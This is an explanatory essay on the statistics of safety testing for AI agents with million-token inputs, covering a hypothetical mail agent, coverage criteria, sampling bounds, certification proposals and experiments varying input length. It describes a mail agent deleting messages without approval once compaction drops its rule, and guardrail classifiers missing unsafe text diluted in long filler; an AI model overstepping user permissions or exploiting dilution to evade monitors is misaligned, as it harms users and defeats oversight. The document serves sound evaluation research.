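# Test coverage for AI safety evaluations with inputs of up to millions of tokens

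## Long inputs, safety tests and what coverage means

In software engineering, test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Engineers list what the tests should reach, such as every line of a program, and report the share they did reach. Evaluators who check large language models for safety give the model chosen inputs and look for behaviour that its developers or users have forbidden. Leading models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now accept around a million words or word-parts at a time, so no set of tests can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Software testers have worked for decades with programs that have too many possible inputs to try one by one, and coverage is one of the main methods they developed to deal with this.

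### Tokens, windows and agents

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character or a whole word, and long words span several tokens. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it uses. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it includes the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, tool definitions, tool results and the answer the model is writing.

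Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other recent models have context windows of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use at most 922,000. Gemini 4 Argon has a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a limit of one million, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A million tokens is roughly 700,000 English words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

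Agents fill context windows much faster than people, few of whom type 2,500 pages. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as mail or a command line, over many steps. The result of each step is added to the window, and the model chooses the next step based on the whole window. A customer whom Anthropic quotes in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that a coding agent can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code.

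When a session nears the limit, many products use compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary so that it fits the window again. Anthropic says this lets a conversation continue indefinitely in most cases. Compaction can also happen before the window is full. In Anthropic's Cowork product, Claude Sonnet 5 compacts at 500,000 tokens, half its window. Summaries leave things out, and the same customer complains that "details vanish." Compaction also means that safety testers can't treat the window size as an upper limit on how much input can affect an agent, because its next action may depend, through a summary, on a session many times longer than the window.

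### How many inputs there are

Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a realistic round figure. Each of a million positions can hold any one of them, so the number of different inputs exactly a million tokens long is

(10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000.

That is a one followed by five million zeros, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about eighty zeros. Including all the shorter inputs increases the number of possible inputs by only one part in 100,000.

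Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but there are too many sensible ones to test. If only one position in a hundred can vary, and only between two tokens, a million-token input still has 10,000 independent choices. That gives 2^10,000 inputs, or about 10^3,010.

A tester can afford to try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page is $8 per million input tokens, so ten thousand tests with a full window cost about $80,000, excluding output. If the tested system is an agent, each further step reads the window again, and a hundred steps add about $20 to each test even at the reduced price of $0.20 per million tokens for cached text. Ten thousand tests cover 10^−4,999,996 of the possible inputs, and a budget a million times as large would raise this share to 10^−4,999,990.

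### An ordinary safety evaluation

In an ordinary safety evaluation, the evaluator collects a set of prompts, runs the model on each and samples an answer. An oracle then decides whether the run failed, meaning that the system did something the tested safety requirement forbids. The oracle may be a rule, a program, a person or a grader, which is usually another language model given marking instructions. The failure rate is the share of runs that failed.

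AgentHarm, for example, is a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) describes its public test set as 44 tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. Each task has four versions, with or without a hint about which tool to call first and with or without step-by-step instructions, for a total of 176 prompts. The tools are imitations, so an agent can appear to search Google or post on X without anything leaving the test environment. A language model grades whether the agent refused the request. Separately, a hand-written rubric gives a harm score between 0 and 1, based on such things as whether the agent called all the necessary tools in the right order.

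Even with so much control, the oracle can mislead. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that a plain refusal rate doesn't distinguish agents that decline immediately from those that decline after starting the task. They also suspect that some refusals on very long inputs had causes other than safety training. A model that could no longer follow the input and declined everything would look very safe on this measure. In a deployed product, components other than the model may also decline requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate classifiers that detect requests in risky areas and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators of such a product have to say whether a failure rate describes the model alone or the model with its filters.

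Test results also depend on chance, because a model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt may pass one run and fail the next. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled once. Software engineers call a test flaky if its outcome varies between runs, and Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, separates two causes. If the outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, ordinary statistics can handle them. If the program or its surroundings have changed between runs, the outcomes are not comparable, and Böhme's remedy is to restore exactly the same state before every run. For an agent with a mailbox, that means putting back every message it deleted in the previous test.

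Hadeliya and colleagues note that earlier safety work relied on short prompts, and that even LongSafety, a benchmark made for long inputs, uses inputs of about 5,000 tokens, or 0.5 per cent of a million-token window. This matters because a model's behaviour can change as inputs grow. In their experiments, refusal rates rose with input length for some models and fell for others.

### The mail agent

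A hypothetical mail agent has a window of one million tokens and tools to search, read, label, send and delete one person's messages. That person has given it a standing rule never to delete mail without their approval. If an average message takes 500 tokens, about 2,000 messages fill the window. Compaction then replaces part of the session with a summary. The rule exists only as text in the session, so if it is in the replaced part, the agent will still have it only if the summary repeats it.

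A run fails if the agent deletes any message without the user's approval. For example, an agent fails if it asks to delete forty messages, gets approval for thirty and deletes all forty. Refusing to touch the mailbox is not a failure, because usefulness is a separate requirement that needs its own tests. Moving a message to the trash counts as deletion, but archiving it does not.

Most of the oracle can be a simple program that compares the log of deletions with the list of approvals. Deciding what counts as approval is harder. A user who writes "clear out the old newsletters" may or may not have approved the deletion of one that arrived last month. The tester has to decide such cases beforehand, or a grader may decide them differently from one run to the next. Böhme says that any statistical guarantee about software vulnerabilities holds only for the kinds that the analysis can recognise.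 Similarly, if the oracle overlooks one kind of unapproved deletion, ten thousand clean runs are no evidence that the agent avoids it.

### Coverage in a ten-line program

Now suppose that a programmer had written the deletion step by hand, with no language model in it:

```
 1  def tidy(message, approved):
 2      action = "keep"
 3      if approved:
 4          action = "delete"
 5      if message.age_in_days > 365:
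 6          action = "delete"
 7      if action == "delete":
 8          mailbox.remove(message)
 9      log(action)
10      return action
```

Line 6 is a mistake. The programmer meant to archive messages more than a year old, and wrote "delete".

A coverage criterion is a list of things that a test suite must exercise, and coverage is the share of them that it does exercise. For statement coverage, the list consists of the program's statements, here its ten lines. For branch coverage, it consists of the ways in which each decision can go. This program has three decisions (lines 3, 5 and 7), each of which can come out true or false, so there are six branches. Four tests exhaust the combinations of approval and age:

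| Test | Approved? | Age in days | Lines that run | Decisions at lines 3, 5, 7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | all but 6 | true, false, true | deletes with approval: pass |
| B | no | 400 | all but 4 | false, true, true | deletes without approval: failure |
| C | yes | 400 | all ten | true, true, true | deletes with approval: pass |
| D | no | 10 | all but 4, 6 and 8 | false, false, false | keeps the message: pass |

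Test A alone runs 90 per cent of the lines and finds no fault. The line it misses, line 6, is the faulty one. Statement coverage helps here because a fault in a line cannot show unless the line runs. Once the programmer sees that line 6 has never run, she knows to try a message more than a year old.

Whether she finds the fault depends on which old message she tries. Test B exposes it. Test C runs every line, giving 100 per cent statement coverage, but the program passes because the user had approved that deletion anyway. Tests C and D together also reach 100 per cent branch coverage, and both pass. A test must run the faulty line to find the fault, but the fault shows only when a message is both old and unapproved, and neither criterion requires a test of that combination.

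Still, the trade-off is worthwhile. The program accepts any message, so it has too many possible inputs to count, while one list has ten entries and the other has six. The lists also come from the program itself, so the programmer doesn't need a theory about what users are likely to send.

### Why a neural network has no obvious counterpart

A language model is a neural network, and it has no such list. It produces each token by running the same long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights that were set during training. The code for this arithmetic is fairly short, and nearly all of it runs whether the input is the word "hello" or 2,500 pages of mail. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but a long input uses most of them. A single test therefore gives almost full statement coverage, which makes the figure useless. If the mail agent tends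 to delete without asking, the cause lies in the combined values of very many weights, so looking for unexecuted lines of code won't find it. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines, but this has its own problems.

The ordinary software around the model does have branches in the traditional sense. For example, the mail agent's product includes code that checks whether the session has grown too long and, if it has, calls for a summary. A test suite made up entirely of short sessions never takes that branch, and a standard coverage tool would reveal this in minutes. But the tool cannot reveal whether the tests have tried enough different summaries, because the model processes every summary with the same code.

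### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

A tester may want to find failures so that somebody can fix them, or to estimate how often failures will occur in use. These aims call for different tests. Finding failures means testing where they are likely to be, while estimating their frequency requires tests that resemble real use, most of which is uneventful.

Real use here means the operational profile: the probability distribution of inputs that the system meets in practice. The residual risk is the probability of failure in use that remains after testing, for a stated requirement and a stated operational profile. If p(x) is the probability that the system meets input x, and q(x) is the elicitation probability of a failure on that input, then the residual risk is

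R = Σ p(x) q(x),

with the sum running over all inputs. Some invented numbers show how much depends on p. Say that 97 per cent of the mail agent's sessions are short and fail once in 10,000 times, while 3 per cent run past a compaction and fail once in 50. Then R = 0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.02, or about 0.0007, which is seven failures in 10,000 sessions. Give the same agent to someone half of whose sessions run past a compaction, and R rises to about 0.01. The agent has not changed at all.

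If the tester draws 1,000 sessions at random from the first user's profile, she can expect 0.7 failures on average and has an even chance of seeing none. If she runs 1,000 sessions that all go past a compaction, she can expect about twenty failures, which are far more useful for repairing the agent. But that failure rate of 2 per cent overstates the risk to the user almost thirtyfold. She can correct it only if she knows that such sessions make up 3 per cent of use, and for a new product that share may be unknown.

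A coverage figure describes how thoroughly tests have searched for failures, not how likely failures are in use. Tests C and D cover every branch of the ten-line program, yet it might fail every day or never, depending on how much old mail its user keeps. Böhme describes a security company that used a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates many test inputs and watches for failures, in the certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was allowed, so the individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme wants to replace that judgement with statistics, but he defines residual risk as the probability that the fuzzer's next input exposes a vulnerability. This equals the risk in use only if the fuzzer draws its inputs from the operational profile, which a fuzzer built to find faults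 is not usually designed to do.

Böhme takes an older objection to any such estimate from the computer scientist John Rushby. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points and infer how the rest will behave, because physical behaviour is continuous. Software is discontinuous, so a passed test gives little reason to expect that a neighbouring input will pass. The objection also applies to neural networks. Their arithmetic is mostly continuous, but tokens are discrete, and there is no intermediate text to test between a message that says "approved" and one that says "unapproved". Böhme answers that statistical estimates don't need continuity, because they treat testing as sampling. That seems right, within limits. A thousand sessions drawn at random from the operational profile support an estimate of the share of all sessions that fail, just as a poll supports an estimate about an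 electorate. They give no assurance about any particular session outside the sample, and an attacker who can choose what arrives in the mailbox does not draw from the profile.

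## What counting and probability prove about finite test suites

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 sessions at random from the mail agent's operational profile, and the agent deletes nothing without approval in any of them. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester rules out every value of p that would give a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time, so her upper limit is the p that solves

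(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a thousand sessions without a failure, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate is higher than that, the chance that the agent passes all thousand sessions and is wrongly certified is less than one in twenty.

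The number of possible inputs appears nowhere in the formula, so it doesn't matter how small a share of them the thousand sessions are.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass every AdvBench prompt 59 per cent of the time. Smaller samples give weaker limits. *Lumos* (2025) reports limits from 50 random jailbreaks (texts meant to get round a model's safety training) for each of ten prompts. For the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the certified share of safe answers did not exceed 79 per cent on any prompt.

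### What one in a million costs

To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean runs. If each run fills a million-token window, that is three trillion tokens, which cost $30 million at $10 per million input tokens, or $24 million at the $8 that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures cover reading each input once. If the agent takes a hundred steps per session, rereading the window at the reduced price for cached text adds about $60 million. A limit of one in 1,000 needs only 3,000 runs, which cost $24,000 at the $8 price, before the extra steps.

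The agent also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is one in two million, half of what the tester allows, she can expect 1.5 failures in three million runs and has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. For a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, the agent must fail less than once in 28 million runs on average. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so she would then need 4.7 million runs in total.

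With so many runs, the grader's errors matter too. A grader that wrongly flags one good run in 1,000 raises 3,000 false alarms in three million runs, all of which need checking. A grader that misses half of the real failures doubles the upper limit on the failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats an AI judge's reported failure rate as a distorted version of the true rate, and designs a test that still limits the chance of certifying a model whose true rate is too high.

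### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers have faced this problem too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system required to fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10^10 hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

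They also asked whether a record of repairs could shorten the testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extend it to predict the effect of further repairs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. The extended curve fell to the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years at ten inputs per second, so even a perfectly accurate curve would not help.

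Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The mail agent comes close to this case, because one person may start a session a day while the developer can run thousands of copies at once. The cost of tokens then limits testing more than time does.

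Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The odds of another failure-free period of the same length are therefore even. If a developer has seen three million sessions without a failure and the product handles a million sessions a day, the chance of a failure within three days of release is even.

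Such strict requirements can be reasonable because heavy use raises the chance that a rare failure will happen at least once. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at 10^−9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Real testers know who built the system and how earlier versions behaved, and they can combine this knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but find that high confidence has to come almost entirely from the prior belief. To expect a median time to failure of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer must more or less have believed in the million hours before testing began. A developer's good record supports only modest beliefs. If all n products of a method have been satisfactory, an observer who had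 no prior knowledge of the method should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being satisfactory. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even assuming that the new product resembles the old ones.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and objected to readers who had taken them to set a fixed numerical limit. They added that faster computers had made much longer tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more. They also argued that good development practice is evidence that the software has no relevant fault, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate.

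This kind of evidence combines well with testing. Say that the tester is 90 per cent sure that a component can never delete mail without approval, and has no idea how often it fails if she is wrong. If θ is her probability that it is perfect, and p is its failure rate otherwise, then after n clean runs she should expect a failure rate of

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)^n / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The expected failure rate is highest when p is close to 1/n. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 runs without a failure, it is at most about one in 25,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for an observer with no prior knowledge.

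Such a belief is hard to justify about a language model by itself. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found non-zero failure probabilities for every model it tested, even with fixed prompts and conservative settings. The belief is more plausible for a short piece of ordinary code that blocks any deletion not on a list of approvals. The tester would still have to check how messages get onto the list.

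Kaur suggests making each test more informative. In a red-team campaign, people or programs try to provoke a failure. If such campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe agents and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the agent is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But the tester has to know the campaign's success rates, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report how often a procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. A campaign of a hundred attempts that build on one another also counts as only one trial.

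### Dividing inputs into classes

In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tests at least one from each. The strict form of partition testing assumes that if one input in a class fails, they all do. This holds for the ten-line program if the classes are the four combinations of approval and age, but not for the class "sessions above 500,000 tokens", because compaction may keep the deletion rule in one such session and drop it in another.

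*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a weaker assumption that suits AI systems better: testers should keep dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that they can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations in 1984. Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, sums up the early studies as indicating that partition testing was not significantly more effective at finding at least one failure. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, found it more valuable when testers define the input classes narrowly around failures they expect. They thought that partition testing as usually practised had little value as a way to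 gain confidence from tests that pass.

The mail agent example shows why the tester's expectations matter so much. As before, 97 per cent of sessions are short and 3 per cent run past a compaction. One kind of session fails once in 50 sessions and the other once in 10,000. The table gives the chance that 100 test sessions reveal at least one failure.

| How the tester chooses 100 sessions | If long sessions fail more | If short sessions fail more |
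|---|---|---|
| At random from the profile | 6.7% | 86% |
| 50 short and 50 long | 64% | 64% |
| 97 short and 3 long | 6.8% | 86% |

Running equal numbers of tests in each class helps a great deal if the tester is right to suspect long sessions, and hurts if she is wrong. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) examines when partition testing does better or worse than random testing. According to Gutjahr (1999), one of its results is that the two methods are equally likely to detect a fault if all classes have the same failure rate.

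The last row of the table illustrates a guarantee. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of use and has failure rate pᵢ, and the tester gives it n × wᵢ of her n tests, the chance of missing every failure satisfies

∏ (1 − pᵢ)^(n wᵢ) ≤ (1 − Σ wᵢ pᵢ)^n.

The right-hand side is the chance that random testing misses them. The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. Testing with proportional numbers is therefore never worse than random testing, though here the gain is only a tenth of a percentage point.

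Gutjahr also points out that the earlier comparisons systematically favoured random testing because they treated the failure rates as known. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each independently has a failure rate of either 0 or 20 per cent, with even odds. One test from each class finds a failure with probability 0.19, while two random tests do so with probability 0.185. The random tests do slightly worse because both may land in the same class, and then the second is less likely to reveal something new.

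### Sampling rare sessions on purpose

The main problem with random testing for long inputs is that the sample may not include any. If sessions above 500,000 tokens make up 0.1 per cent of use, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will contain none of them with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. An agent that failed in every such session could then pass all the tests. The 0.3 per cent limit for a clean sample still holds for the overall failure rate, because these sessions can add at most 0.1 percentage points to it, but people who use long sessions could face a much higher rate.

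Stratified sampling deals with this. The tester fixes the number of sessions from each class, draws them at random within the class, and weights the results by the class's share of use. Say she runs 900 shorter sessions with no failures and 100 long ones with five. Her estimate of the residual risk is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one failure in 20,000 sessions. The unweighted share, five in 1,000, would be a hundred times too high. By random sampling alone, she would have needed about 100,000 sessions to get 100 long ones.

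The overall limit does not improve. If she splits the permitted 5 per cent error between the classes, the limits are 0.41 per cent for shorter sessions and 11 per cent for long ones. Weighted by how common each class is, they add up to 0.42 per cent, slightly worse than the 0.3 per cent from a random sample with no failures. Almost all of the 0.42 per cent comes from the shorter sessions, because she ran fewer of them than a random sample would include. But she learns more about the long sessions, and she can reuse that knowledge. If half of another person's sessions are long, the same results give an estimated failure rate of 2.5 per cent, as long as that person's long sessions resemble the ones she tested.

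Wiesbrock gives an example of what happens without the weights. An image classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94 per cent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 per cent. Weighting the results by the numbers of cats and dogs in Germany gives 90.7 per cent. A covering array, which is designed to include combinations of input properties, doesn't supply such weights either.

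### Proposals for certifying AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 turn this arithmetic into certification procedures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. If there are several operating conditions, the developer weights the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, as in stratified sampling.

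The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system with a target of 10^−9 failures per hour. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average whatever the shape of the distribution, and notes that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance. For a failure probability of 10^−9 and 99 per cent confidence, the inequality requires ln(100)/(2 × 10^−18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 samples. Even the zero-failure bound requires 4.6 billion clean runs, which is far out of reach for sessions of a million tokens.

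The scheme also relies on a tool called RoMA, which can estimate a failure rate without observing any failures. It makes many small changes to an input, records the network's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to these scores to estimate how often they would cross a threshold. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a normal curve when the changes are random typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then doesn't hold. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were about 94 per cent. This is good accuracy for a failure rate of about 6 per cent, but it provides no evidence of accuracy for rates near 10^−9.

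Wiesbrock's proposal focuses on the operational profile. Testers describe the operating conditions as a tree of properties, stating how often each value occurs and how the properties depend on one another. A program then calculates the probability of every class, and the testers draw their tests from this model. The number of tests depends on the tolerated risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. If both risks are 5 per cent, it takes about 31,500 sessions to show that an agent that fails once in 2,000 sessions meets a limit of one failure in 1,000. The zero-failure test needs about a tenth as many sessions, but an agent this good would pass it only 22 per cent of the time.

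### Are the runs independent?

Testers are unlikely to build a separate mailbox for each of 3,000 sessions. They might build 120 and run 25 sessions in each. If sessions in the same mailbox tend to pass or fail together, they provide less information than 3,000 independent sessions would. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 sessions count as about 880 and the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.34 per cent. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. In the worst case, each mailbox either always fails or never does, so there are only 120 independent results and the limit is 2.5 per cent.

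Such grouping is cheaper because rereading a cached input costs a fortieth as much as reading a new one. Repeats also help measure the elicitation probability of a single input. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps*, estimates were near zero after a few samples and rose before they settled. But testers cannot learn how the agent behaves in another mailbox by repeating tests on the same one.

Readers can't always make the correction from published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Without that number, readers can't calculate the rate of harm per response, which is the rate users face.

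When agents are tested, the steps of a task also depend on one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that start an agent at each of several milestones on the way to a dangerous outcome. It reanalyses a record of ten failed attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record limits its chance of completing the task within 185 attempts to 1 per cent, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only ten attempts.

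Both results fail if a hidden cause links the attempts. Suppose that compaction has removed the deletion rule in 1 per cent of sessions, and that the agent passes two milestones in those sessions and in no others. Each milestone, tested separately in fresh sessions, has a success rate of 1 per cent, and multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000. But the agent passes both in one session out of 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no history raises the chance of success above the tested rate. They state that the evaluation does not test this assumption.

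### Does anyone know the operational profile?

A sample with no failures is evidence about real use only if something connects the distribution of test inputs to the distribution of inputs in use. Kaur proves this by showing that all the failures may lie among inputs that are extremely rare in the tests and very common in use. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The failure rate in use can exceed the rate under test conditions by as much as d. To certify a failure rate of one in a million, the tester must therefore know the distribution of inputs in use to within about one part in a million, or have separate grounds for thinking that the sessions she left out are harmless. If one session in 10,000 is of a kind she never thought of, and the agent always fails in it, the true failure rate is a hundred times the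 limit, even after three million clean runs.

Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

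Wiesbrock argues that any approximation to the real profile is better than none. This is reasonable for common failures, where an error of a few per cent in the weights shifts the estimate by a similar amount. For rare failures, most of the risk may lie in a class of inputs that the approximation omits.

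## Controlled experiments that vary the length of the input

Stratified sampling helps only if the tester divides sessions by a property that affects how often they fail. The mail agent example divided them by length and used an invented number for its effect. To measure such an effect, a researcher keeps a request fixed, changes one property of the text around it and measures the model's behaviour again. If the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain, the property caused the change, at least for that model and those requests. These experiments can't show how often long sessions occur in use.

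### The same tasks with more text around them

Hadeliya and colleagues used the 44 AgentHarm tasks in their easiest form, with the hint and the step-by-step instructions, because every agent could complete them in that form without padding. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding and ran harmful and harmless tasks with at least three random seeds. The table gives the results for padding of random tokens placed after the task.

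| Model and window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grows | Scores on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million | from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 | to zero, with a severe drop between 50,000 and 100,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | slightly down at first, then a jump near the limit of the window | down 10 points |
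| GPT-5, 400,000 | very high throughout, up to 150,000 | no runs beyond 10,000, because of the cost |

Hadeliya and colleagues report Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10 per cent in the abstract, but as half of the initial 80 per cent in the results. Refusals fell by either figure, but the size of the fall is uncertain. With 44 tasks, a measured rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate is far too large to be chance, but differences of five or ten points between conditions could easily be due to chance.

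The refusal rates are easy to misread because they don't show whether the agent could still do the tasks. At 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it also scored zero on harmless tasks and much lower on harmful ones, so it had become more useless than dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but its scores on harmless tasks halved. Testers therefore need to record whether the agent refused, completed the task or did neither, and to include harmless tasks at every length as a control.

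These models are from 2025, and newer ones can do useful work on far longer inputs. On GraphWalks, a test of searching a graph written out in the input, Claude Fable 5 scored 79 per cent at a million tokens, up from 68 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. This improvement helps users but removes an accidental protection, because an agent that can still work at 500,000 tokens can also finish a harmful task at that length. Grok 4 Fast mostly could not finish harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens.

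As the padding grew, a larger share of refusals also came after the agent had already used a tool, especially with Grok 4 Fast. The mail agent, for example, might refuse only after its first thirty deletions.

The only run above 500,000 tokens in any of the experiments described here used GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, with 800,000 tokens of padding. The model did even worse on its tasks than at 200,000 tokens, but it refused less often. A tester who had stopped at 200,000 tokens would have concluded that refusals rise with length.

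### What the padding contains and where it stands

Hadeliya and colleagues also tried padding made of fiction, of encyclopaedia articles related to the task, and of other task descriptions that the agent was told to ignore. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on the harmful tasks with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and, lowest, other task descriptions. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order.

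Many messages in a mailbox contain requests, so its contents are more like a set of other tasks than a novel. A tester who fills the context window with free, convenient public-domain fiction may therefore underestimate how much real mail disrupts the agent.

In both models tested for position, padding after the task did more damage than padding before it, probably because it put a long gap between the instructions and the work. The mail agent's rule is in the worse position, because the user states it at the start and all the mail comes after it. An agent that loses track of a harmful task does less harm, but the mail agent would do more harm if it lost track of the rule and still remembered to tidy the mailbox. AgentHarm's scores can't measure this second failure, because its tasks contain a harmful aim and not a rule against it.

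The position of harmful material also matters. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 found more of the harmful sentences in the first third than in the middle, and fewest in the last third. The instructions came before the list, so distance from the instructions might explain this result as well, though neither team tested that directly. Recognising a harmful sentence is also a different task from refusing to act on it.

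### Length or dilution?

Adding filler makes the input longer and also makes the important part a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects for guardrails, which are classifiers that flag unsafe inputs to or outputs from a language model. They placed a short unsafe text in harmless Wikipedia passages, at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. For comparison, they filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text, which made the input longer without diluting the unsafe content.

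With harmless filler, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell from 76 to 25 per cent. With copies it fell from 85 to 68 per cent. Length alone thus cost about 18 percentage points, while length and dilution together cost 51. The averages cover thirteen classifiers, and these differed enormously:

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
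| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64% | 17% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56% | 9% | 7% |

Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. This is true of the average, but the classifier NemotronGuardV2 did better at 32,768 words than at 4,096.

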